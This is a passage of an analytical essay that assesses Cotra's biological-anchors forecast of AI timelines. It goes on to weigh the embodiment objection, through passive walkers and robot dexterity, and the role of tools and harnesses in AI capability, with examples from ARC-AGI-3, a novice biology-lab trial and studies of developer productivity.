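The total of 3.6 is a simplification, because Cotra's rates change over time. The interactive version of Davidson's model uses growth of about 2.5 times a year, close to Cotra's trends after 2025. Epoch's figure in the comparison may be too low. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a likely range of 4 to 6. Combined with threefold yearly gains from algorithms, that would be about 15 times a year. The gap could therefore be wider than in Alexander's figures.

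The algorithmic forecast relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six programs for classifying images, released between 2012 and 2019, and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The newest needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet had. The computation required had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

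She slowed this rate further, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but could improve the training of a transformative model only indirectly, since nobody had trained one. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Using the image study's rate unchanged would have removed about a third of her error on algorithms. The rest came from applying a rate for image classifiers to the most advanced AI. She acknowledged that she had done "very little research" on the subject and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

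Alexander attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy one, with fewer improvements left to find. The rate at which prices fall varies similarly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

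The current estimate of threefold progress a year is uncertain and depends on what counts as progress. It covers the main training phase and excludes later refinements, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses advances that let a model handle much longer texts. These advances make new tasks practical, but a measure of how much compute a model needs to match an earlier score may miss them.

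Crox reran Davidson's model with updated inputs, which moved its date from 2040 to about 2030. Correcting the growth rates with Epoch's numbers, which Alexander credits for the change, moved the date only to late 2034 by itself. The rest came from Crox's assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a figure he admitted was hard to support with data.

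Another explanation for why the original dates look too late is that the model lacked the feedback loop Davidson later added. A former recipient of Open Philanthropy's funding gives this as the main reason in a reply to Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Adding the loop brings the model's date forward by about ten years. But Alexander judged in 2026 that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development, so the loop can't explain why effective compute had exceeded the forecast by then.

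### How much each error moves the date

A short sum shows how the inputs compare. If effective compute multiplies by g every year, the time needed to reach a target is:

years = log₁₀(target ÷ starting compute) ÷ log₁₀(g)

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP. A target of 10³⁵, close to the medium-horizon anchor, is 12 powers of ten higher. At 3.6 times a year, the gap takes about 22 years to close, which gives 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it takes about 12 years, which gives 2032. (Cotra's own median is later than 2042, partly because her growth rates slow down and partly because she set aside 10% for targets beyond all the anchors.)

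If the target is wrong by a factor of 10,000, the date moves by about seven years at the slower growth rate and about four at the faster one. Misjudging the growth rate by only a factor of three moved the date by ten years, because that error compounds every year and an error in the target counts once.

However, an error in the brain's rate of computation can produce a larger error in the target. In the three neural-network anchors, which carry 65% of the probability, a higher brain figure implies a larger network that does more computation on each example and also needs more examples. Cotra notes that each power of ten in the model's rate of computation adds about two powers of ten to the training total. An error of four powers of ten in the brain estimate would then move the date by about 14 years at the slower growth rate or eight years at the faster one. Only a very large error in the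 brain estimate would affect the forecast as much as the wrong growth rate did, but estimates of the brain's computation are uncertain enough to allow one.

The choice of horizon also matters more than Alexander suggests. He writes that differences between the horizons hardly register on this scale, but the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven powers of ten apart, which amounts to 13 years at the slower rate and seven at the faster one. He is more convincing when he says that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the middle anchor barely changes the model's median.

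*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, an early critique, points out that most of the work went into the training requirement and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending. By the sum above, more work on the growth rates would have been worthwhile. It was also easier to get better data on them, since researchers can measure yearly growth but can't check a training requirement until someone meets it.

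### Do facts about the brain tell us anything about machines?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computers work by different methods, so knowing what resources one uses doesn't help us predict what the other will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers first drew 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find methods that no one could yet describe, which an estimate based on the methods of 2020 can't account for.

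The model's defenders reply that natural and human-made things differ by fairly regular amounts. Cotra reports that when Paul Christiano compared several technologies with their natural counterparts, the human versions typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture and 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. If AI fits the same pattern, the brain's computation plus an allowance is a reasonable guess at how much computation AI will need. The evidence is thin, though. The same former grantee who defends the model calls this "kind of a crazy" argument in absolute terms, and would want to see more comparisons and the same ones repeated for earlier dates such as 1950.

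Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's prediction of new methods has not come true so far. The relation between compute and performance has mostly held. The largest change came in about 2024, when developers began having models use much more computation while answering, but Alexander considers this too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky's second argument gave two routes to an earlier date. If existing methods worked well, they could succeed before the 2050s, and if they didn't, researchers would have decades to find better ones. Alexander thinks we are on the first route, which would make Yudkowsky right that the forecast was too late, even though the new methods have not appeared.

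We can already roughly test the lifetime anchor, which is the lowest. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, the same training would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet few people would call Grok 4 transformative. The short-horizon anchor's median is about 100 times higher than this adjusted figure for Grok 4.

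Alexander believes that the short-horizon anchor has failed too, because AI systems can now complete tasks that take people hours and still fall short of human-level AI. But he mixes up two meanings of "horizon": his evidence is about the length of the tasks a trained system can complete, while Cotra's horizon is about the length of the examples used to train it. One of her reasons for taking short horizons seriously was that skills learned on short examples might carry over to longer work. If a model trained mostly to predict the next word can complete programming tasks that take people hours, that supports the short-horizon anchor, though only to a limited extent, because developers now also train models on longer tasks.

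The arrival of human-level AI at one of the anchors would be weak evidence that the brain was a good guide. The anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, it would pass through that whole range between 2025 and about 2038, so an arrival at any time in those years would be close to one of the anchors. Yudkowsky's claim that the anchors carry no information has not been settled.

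### A complicated model with a few decisive inputs

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that the elaborate model was mostly a restatement of Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing. If computing keeps getting cheaper, any requirement eventually becomes affordable, including one based on the whole of animal evolution.

Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that this one was still useful for calculating a date. He also doubts that Moore's law will matter much, because human-level AI now seems likely to arrive before the trend breaks down. But Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms relied on one paper about image classifiers. That input turned out to hurt the forecast's accuracy most, so Nostalgebraist's general point has held up better than his main example.

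Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, came closer to identifying the actual error. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the trends in prices and algorithms instead of ranges that could change over time. Allowing for algorithms to improve by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 a year would have given early dates more weight. Alexander reports that the model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the one typically expected today.

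Different inputs could also have made the forecast worse. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, answered questions about several of the model's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their answers into the model and got substantially different results. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to double about every eight years after 2025, much more slowly than Cotra expected. Spending has so far been closer to her forecast than to theirs.

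### A limit on the date instead of a prediction

Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms but thought people had misread the model's purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends it as a way to set limits on the date. The evolution anchor provides one such limit. Evolution was a wasteful search, with enormous populations and a noisy signal of which animals were better, so someone who could afford as much computation as evolution used in total should be able to do better. Karnofsky argues that if that much computation becomes affordable this century, transformative AI is likely this century, even if the model's other details are wrong.

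Events since 2020 have strengthened this argument, because faster growth makes every anchor affordable sooner. It still gives only a loose limit. The model left a 10% chance that even as much computation as evolution used would be too little, and a developer also needs suitable training tasks, which money may not buy. A limit of 2100 also doesn't help a government choose between preparing for 2030 and preparing for 2060. People needed the median for that. Yudkowsky complains in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's funding decisions reflected a median of about 30 years. One respondent disputes how much difference the median made, arguing that the foundation took the chance of AI within two decades seriously and spent heavily on it.

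Karnofsky suspected in 2021 that the forecast dates were too late. He found it hard to rule out that researchers would discover methods far more efficient than brute-force training, and he thought the model put too much weight on long training examples. His suspicion looks justified if human-level AI is close.

That condition also applies to Alexander's verdict that the forecast was "twenty years too late". Experts don't agree that human-level AI exists yet, so he is comparing Cotra's forecast with newer forecasts. He says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, though in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still gave a median of 2050, using a demanding definition. If human-level AI does arrive in about 2050, Cotra's original date will be right, but possibly by luck. If effective compute had kept growing at 10.7 times a year, it would have passed even the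 evolution anchor 12 years earlier. In that case, her anchors would have been far too low and her growth rate far too slow, and the two errors would have cancelled out. If growth slows sharply because developers run out of money or electricity, the anchors could still be about right.

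## Does intelligence need a body?

The objection from embodiment combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that a mind cannot develop without a body. The second is that a body does some of the work that a brain or computer would otherwise have to do. The third is that bodily skill is a large part of intelligence and that the usual tests of machines leave it out.

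### Can a mind develop without a body?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligence needs a body. At the time, most AI researchers wrote programs that applied explicit rules to symbols, and Dreyfus thought human skill worked differently. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver responds to the feel of the car and the road. Dreyfus called this skilled coping and thought it depended on having a body, with needs, in a world where things matter to it. Neural networks don't rely on explicit rules, but in 1992 he argued that they too would need a humanlike body and humanlike needs to generalise from examples as people do.

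The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar view from engineering. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system must get its knowledge through sensors and express its goals through physical action, rather than rely on typed input and output. As support, he noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. From this timing he inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can move about and react to its surroundings.

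How long a step took in evolution is a poor measure of its difficulty, however. Evolution wasn't working toward writing, and a step can take a long time because the conditions for it are rare. Brooks considered another reading of the same timetable, that symbols were the key invention and researchers could start with them. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. This was reasonable evidence about the robots of the 1980s, but weak evidence about programs that never have to move.

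Language models have since learned from text, and many of them from images too, without any body. Some did very well on the Mathematical Olympiad problems, and others write software that would take a programmer hours. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing listed language among the fields in which a machine without a body might show intelligence, but he worried that it depended too much on sense organs and movement. Brooks now accepts that language models succeeded without any of the grounding in experience that "everyone had expected".

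Language models still depend on bodies indirectly, because people with bodies wrote the text they learn from. A model can learn that wet soap is slippery only because people who have held it described it. But that text already exists, so this dependence doesn't stop anyone from building capable machines. Whether the models have minds or only skills is a dispute about what a mind is, and it doesn't change what they can do or whether a system without a body could be dangerous.

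### Work that the body does

Brooks's robots make a better case that a body and its surroundings can take over some of a computer's work. Herbert, which his group built at MIT, wandered through offices and collected empty drink cans from desks. It had 24 slow processors and no central model of its surroundings. The part of the program that found cans only turned the robot to face them, and sent no message to the part that controlled the arm. The arm controller began a reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert would therefore take a can from a person the same way it took one from a desk.

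Brooks's explanation was that "the world is its own best model". A robot that can look again doesn't have to store and update a description of the room. Two of his other robots, toy cars called Tom and Jerry, avoided obstacles and followed moving objects using a single chip with 256 logic gates.

This method works only while the relevant things are present. Someone planning a journey for next month has to think about trains and hotels that they can't see. Brooks admitted that he could only hope the approach would extend to more sophisticated tasks, and that he didn't yet know how to combine more than about a dozen of these independent modules.

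Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard extended the idea from a robot's surroundings to its materials in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006). When someone picks up a glass, the soft skin of the fingertips moulds to the surface, so the brain doesn't have to calculate exactly where each finger should go. Researchers call this morphological computation, though the skin doesn't calculate anything.

### A machine that walks without a controller

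The clearest example is the passive walker, a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope with no controller driving its legs. Such walking toys date back to at least an 1888 patent, according to *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still*. In *Passive Dynamic Walking*, McGeer (1990) worked out why these machines keep walking and built one to test his calculations. It had stiff legs with curved feet and a hinge at the hip. One leg was a linked pair, with one half on each side of the other leg, so the machine couldn't fall sideways.

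During each step, the leg on the ground tips forward over its curved foot and carries the hip forward. The other leg swings from the hip like a pendulum, and the time this takes depends mainly on gravity, the leg's length and how its mass is distributed. When the swinging foot lands, the legs switch roles. The landing loses some energy, which the machine regains by moving downhill.

To explain why the gait is steady, McGeer compares the machine to a wagon wheel with no rim, rolling down a slope on the ends of its spokes. Let v be the wheel's speed just after a spoke lands. Before the next spoke lands, the descent adds a fixed amount, G, to v². The impact then leaves the wheel with a fraction η of its speed, so:

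v²(next) = η² × (v² + G)

The wheel settles at the speed where each impact removes as much energy as the descent adds. A faster wheel loses more energy than it gains and slows down, while a slower one loses less and speeds up. Each step multiplies any error in v² by η², where η is the fraction of its speed the wheel keeps at each landing. If each landing takes away a tenth of the speed, η is 0.9 and the error shrinks by about a fifth per step.

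The walking machine can go wrong in more ways, but it recovers from small errors in a similar way, without sensors to measure them or a program to correct them. For a 2.5% slope, on which the machine walked at 0.46 metres per second, McGeer calculated that an error in speed would shrink to 70% of its size with each step, leaving about 3% after ten steps. A mismatch between speed and step length shrinks to 83% with each step, as the steps alternate between too long and too short.

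Such walkers work only in a narrow range of conditions. Many need a starting speed within a few percent of the right one, and a little friction in the hip can stop the gait. McGeer's machine also used tiny motors to lift its feet. The motors wasted about 3 joules per step, compared with the 0.2 joules lost in the walking itself. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) later built a walker with knees that needed no such motors. It stood 85 centimetres tall and walked down a slope of 3.1 degrees at about half a metre per second without falling sideways.

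The slope isn't essential either. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) added small power sources to the same kind of machine and got three robots to walk on level ground. In the Cornell robot, each ankle pushed off when the opposite foot landed. According to *Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers*, its control program had 68 lines of code and received about 20 bits of information per step, about seven of which concerned contact with the ground. The robot used about as much energy for its weight as a walking person. They estimated that Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot that controlled all its joints precisely, used about 16 times as much.

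The Cornell robot could only walk forward, and at its best it succeeded on about 30% of attempts. Another of the robots, built at MIT, could start, stop, steer and adapt to different floors. It carried a much more powerful computer and learned to walk on level ground in about ten minutes, or 600 steps, by making small changes to 35 numbers as it walked. Earlier attempts to teach two-legged robots to walk had needed far more trials, but this robot's body could already walk down a slope with its ankles locked, so the learning program only had to find corrections. A suitable body can therefore reduce the computation needed for training as well as for control.

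### What this means for counting a brain's FLOP

If someone estimated how much computation human walking requires by programming a robot to control every joint, the estimate would include work that a person's legs partly do by themselves. An estimate based on how many synapses the brain has and how often they pass signals avoids this mistake, but it doesn't measure how much computation a machine with a different body needs. A machine with stiffer legs may need more computation than a person to walk equally well.

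Engineers can deliberately replace part of what a robot's body does with electronic control. Early versions of Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics, had fibreglass springs in their legs. A commenter who appears to be one of Digit's makers explains, under a later essay by Brooks, that better control now lets motors imitate the springs.

Walking requires very little computation compared with the uncertainty about how much the brain does. The MIT robot did all its control and learning on a 700 MHz Pentium, which could perform at most a few billion operations per second. Cotra's central figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is several hundred thousand times higher. Even if the legs save the brain a thousand times as much computation as that Pentium could do, her total would change by less than 1%. Passive walkers show that the body contributes to walking, but they don't show that a brain-scale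 comparison is wrong by a large factor.

Hands may be a different matter, since nobody knows how much computation a good hand saves.

### Is movement harder than reasoning?

Hans Moravec, who made some of the early forecasts based on the brain, observed that computers could match adults at reasoning long before they could match small children at seeing and moving. In *The Universal Robot*, he recalls that researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox.

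Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, expected people to keep doing construction, repair and cleaning even if computers soon took over most work with information. He argued that a computer does arithmetic with very few switching operations, while people do it laboriously with brains that evolved for other purposes. Brains have the advantage in seeing, which evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve.

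Moravec continued to compare computers with brains despite this. He thought that seeing and moving needed a lot of computation, and he estimated the whole brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects light. He notes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that robots began to succeed at tasks such as fast long-distance driving in the 1990s, when the computers available to them went from one million to 100 million instructions per second.

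The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he points out that nobody has tested it and argues that it mainly reflects what AI researchers choose to work on. Such a selection effect could easily produce the pattern, because researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines or that look hopeless for both. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, whether or not the pattern holds across all tasks.

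Narayanan also denies that the paradox can predict which problems will be hard. The evidence partly supports him, because people recognise faces and understand speech without effort, and computers now do both well. Working with the hands, however, is still easy for people and hard for machines, as Moravec described. How much that matters depends on which tasks count as intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition covers physical surroundings as well as puzzles, but most language-model benchmarks don't test physical skill. Brooks chose his title because he thought it unfair to dismiss an elephant's intelligence because it doesn't play chess, and it would be equally unfair to dismiss a language model because it can't fold a shirt.

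### What robots can do with their hands

Robots can now do some household tasks in places they have never been. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described a model called π0.5. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The company tested the model in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. It could put dishes in a sink or clothes in a laundry basket, and it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test rooms. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles.

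Longer tasks remain difficult. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in simulated homes, with partial credit for unfinished work, and the winning entry scored about 26%.

Robots have much less data to learn from than language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. One of the largest robot datasets announced that year, from the company Generalist AI, held 270,000 hours of manipulation, or about 31 years. An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of handling objects, but the first figure is roughly 3,000 times the second. Much robot data is also repetitive, because it comes from people who operate a robot by remote control and repeat a short task hundreds of times.

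In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that robots need a different kind of data as well as more of it. Machine learning has succeeded at transcribing speech, labelling images and generating text, and in each case, he says, engineers first put the data into a form that suited human hearing, sight or language. Speech systems, for example, divide sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone companies that needed to know which parts of a voice a listener has to hear. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and play back touch.

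Brooks argues that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Yet Tesla and another robot company, Figure, had said they would train humanoid robots mainly on video of people working. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with "even minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with a statement in March 2025 by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that the problem was only a few years from being solved.

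The weakest part of Brooks's argument is the claim about specially prepared data. His example for images is the convolutional network, whose design imitates cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) showed that a network with much less built-in knowledge of images could match or outperform convolutional networks if trained on enough images. The preparation helped when data was scarce, and data on touch is very scarce, so Brooks may still be right about the next few years.

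Some of Brooks's readers questioned whether touch is necessary at all. One mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, that her dexterity is visibly different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could find the right object in a bag they can't see into. Another reader suggested that a robot could learn the same tasks with other sensors. Brooks didn't dispute this and said he was criticizing the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone. The match-lighting test with numbed fingertips is also less conclusive than it looks, because the woman had learned to use her hands with touch and had no time to practise without it, yet still lit the match eventually.

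A third reader pointed out that sceptics had once said the same about language, claiming that it couldn't be learned without access to the things words refer to. This is the best reply to Brooks, but the reader also gave the main objection to it, which is that no collection of recorded hand movements compares with the text available on the internet.

Brooks had cited a list by his colleague Benjie Holson of 15 tasks that an eight-year-old can do but humanoid robots couldn't, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported testing its robots on several of these tasks, including washing a greasy pan and turning a key in a lock. The robots used cameras and simple two-fingered grippers and succeeded in about half of their attempts, which suggests that cameras can do more than Brooks expected. But engineers had trained the robots on demonstrations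 of each task, and Brooks's essay acknowledged that a robot hand can learn one task well without being able to do others. No robot has yet demonstrated the general dexterity needed to take over a person's manual job.

### What a comparison with the brain omits

A machine that matches the brain's FLOP/s still lacks hands, skin and springy legs, and the experience that comes through them. Cotra's lifetime anchor allows extra computation for networks to learn from more experience than a child gets, which assumes that the experience is available. Enough text was available because people had been writing for thousands of years. But a developer who wants to teach a robot to plaster a wall could have all the computing power in Cotra's table but very few recordings of what plastering feels like. The developer can use computing power to let the robot practise in simulation, which has worked well for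 walking but works less well for soft or sticky materials that are hard to simulate.

The comparison can also set the target too high. Most of the human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and a machine that only does mathematics may not need a counterpart to it. We can't simply subtract those neurons from the estimate, because the cerebellum also contributes to thought and its neurons are mostly small, with few connections. Still, a whole-brain figure could be too high for a machine that proves theorems, even if it is too low for one that repairs pipes.

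## How much of a system's ability comes from its tools and surroundings?

The objection from context extends the argument about bodies to other things people and machines rely on, such as notebooks, instruments and colleagues.

### Otto's notebook and a ship's bridge

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind, a view they call active externalism. One of the two claims that the philosopher Brie Gertler, a critic of the view, identifies in their argument is that a device can be part of someone's thinking, such as a calculator they always carry and use. Similarly, players of the video game Tetris turn a falling shape on the screen to see whether it will fit. This takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with about a second to turn it in the mind.

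The more contentious claim is that a belief can be outside the brain. Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address there, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Otto always carries the notebook and trusts it without checking, so they argue that it does the same job for him as memory does for Inga. On their view, he believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up. Other philosophers, including Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, object that something can support thinking without being part of it. We can estimate capability without settling this, because Otto can reach the museum with his notebook and probably can't without it.

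The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins applied a similar idea to groups in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), after studying navigation aboard a US Navy ship. Near land, the crew worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks and read their bearings. A third wrote the bearings in a log, and a fourth drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position. Nobody did the whole calculation, and the chart made it much easier, because drawing lines on an accurate map replaces a lot of trigonometry. When the ship's gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour, the crew had to correct each bearing by hand. After a few dozen bearings, they were sharing the arithmetic efficiently, in a way nobody had planned.

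Testing each sailor alone would be a poor guide to how well the crew navigates the ship. But we can still measure what the people and the tools each contribute, by changing the person and keeping the tools the same, or the other way round. This is easier with AI than with a crew, because researchers can run exactly the same model in two harnesses.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation behind it is ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded. According to the paper that introduced the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model's score for a completed level is:

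score = (h ÷ a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical human tester needed, and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on a level, and an unfinished level scores zero. The rules cap the credit for using fewer actions than the person and give later levels more weight.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

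The harness matters because a language model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to send it a record of the game before each move. The standard harness sends what the model was shown and its visible replies, but leaves out the private reasoning behind those replies. When the record gets too long, it deletes the oldest moves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for long conversations. It keeps the private reasoning, and when the record gets too long, it replaces older moves with a summary, which developers call compaction.

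In the standard harness, Astra is in much the same position as Otto. It can keep a conclusion for later only by writing it in a reply, often before it is clear which conclusions will matter.

OpenAI had drawn attention to this problem in July, when an earlier model did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move, because the harness had discarded its reasoning. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the later comparison with Astra itself. It also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move:

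| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve, the Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. The summaries probably account for much of that gain. Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because without reasoning it does more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

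In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) separated the effects by testing a different model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four of the games. The gap between the two harnesses was 63 points. Replacing deletion with summaries closed 86% of the gap when the harness also prompted the model to take notes. Without that prompt, summaries closed 43%, and sending back the private reasoning closed the rest. Good notes can apparently provide much of the benefit of preserved reasoning, though these figures come from a single run of each version on each game.

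Lencevicius also tested when losing a fact matters. In each text scenario, a small OpenAI model saw a fact early and later had to pick it from ten options. With the full record, the model succeeded in all 200 scenarios. When the harness deleted the fact, it succeeded in 15, which is close to chance. When the harness deleted the fact but the model could look it up again, it succeeded in all 200. A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern.

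Brooks's robots didn't need a stored description of the room because they could always look again. In ARC-AGI-3, the screen shows where things are but not what the model has already worked out about the rules. If the harness deletes those conclusions, the model needs extra moves to work them out again, and each extra move lowers its score.

Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they serve different purposes. The standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. For a company deciding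 whether to use Astra, or a government worried about what people could do with it, the higher figure is more relevant because any developer can turn on the same features.

A harness can also contain strategies that people worked out. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one of these harnesses raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because the scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them. This objection doesn't apply to Astra's 99.9%, since preserved reasoning and summaries aren't specific to these games.

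The harness's share of a score varies. Better memory features added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 for Astra at maximum effort. The two models still weren't equal with these features, as Sol reached only 38.3%, and on easier games than Astra's. Models have also improved greatly without them. In March 2026, the best score on ARC Prize's official leaderboard was 0.5%, and by September Astra had reached 62.7% with a harness that was still minimal.

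### From a test score to useful work

Benchmarks usually test a model alone, but in practice a person often works with it, and that person's skill affects the result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a laboratory. Language models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus.

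Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading language models of mid-2025 and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Each person worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that represented the steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was finishing three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) finished all three.

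The trial was too small to rule out a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling results from all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through the procedures.

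Part of the gap between the written-test and laboratory results probably comes from the users. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, but a beginner often can't. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements. Language models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

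In software, the users are often skilled and the tools are newer, but much of the gain still never reaches the public. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Among developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision, lines of code rose about 17-fold. Commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, but projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps grew moderately, but people's total use of new apps did not.

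Demirer and colleagues attribute this to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. In their model, the output of each stage depends on A, the work that arrives from the previous stage, and H, the human effort added to it. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If A and H have equal weight, which is a simplification, this means:

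output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When A and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited amount of A raises it by only 26% if human effort stays the same. The limit no longer applies if AI takes over the human part as well.

Demirer and colleagues could judge software quality only indirectly and had little information about programs that companies write for their own use. People also take time to discover new apps, so use may catch up later.

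### Can intelligence run away by itself?

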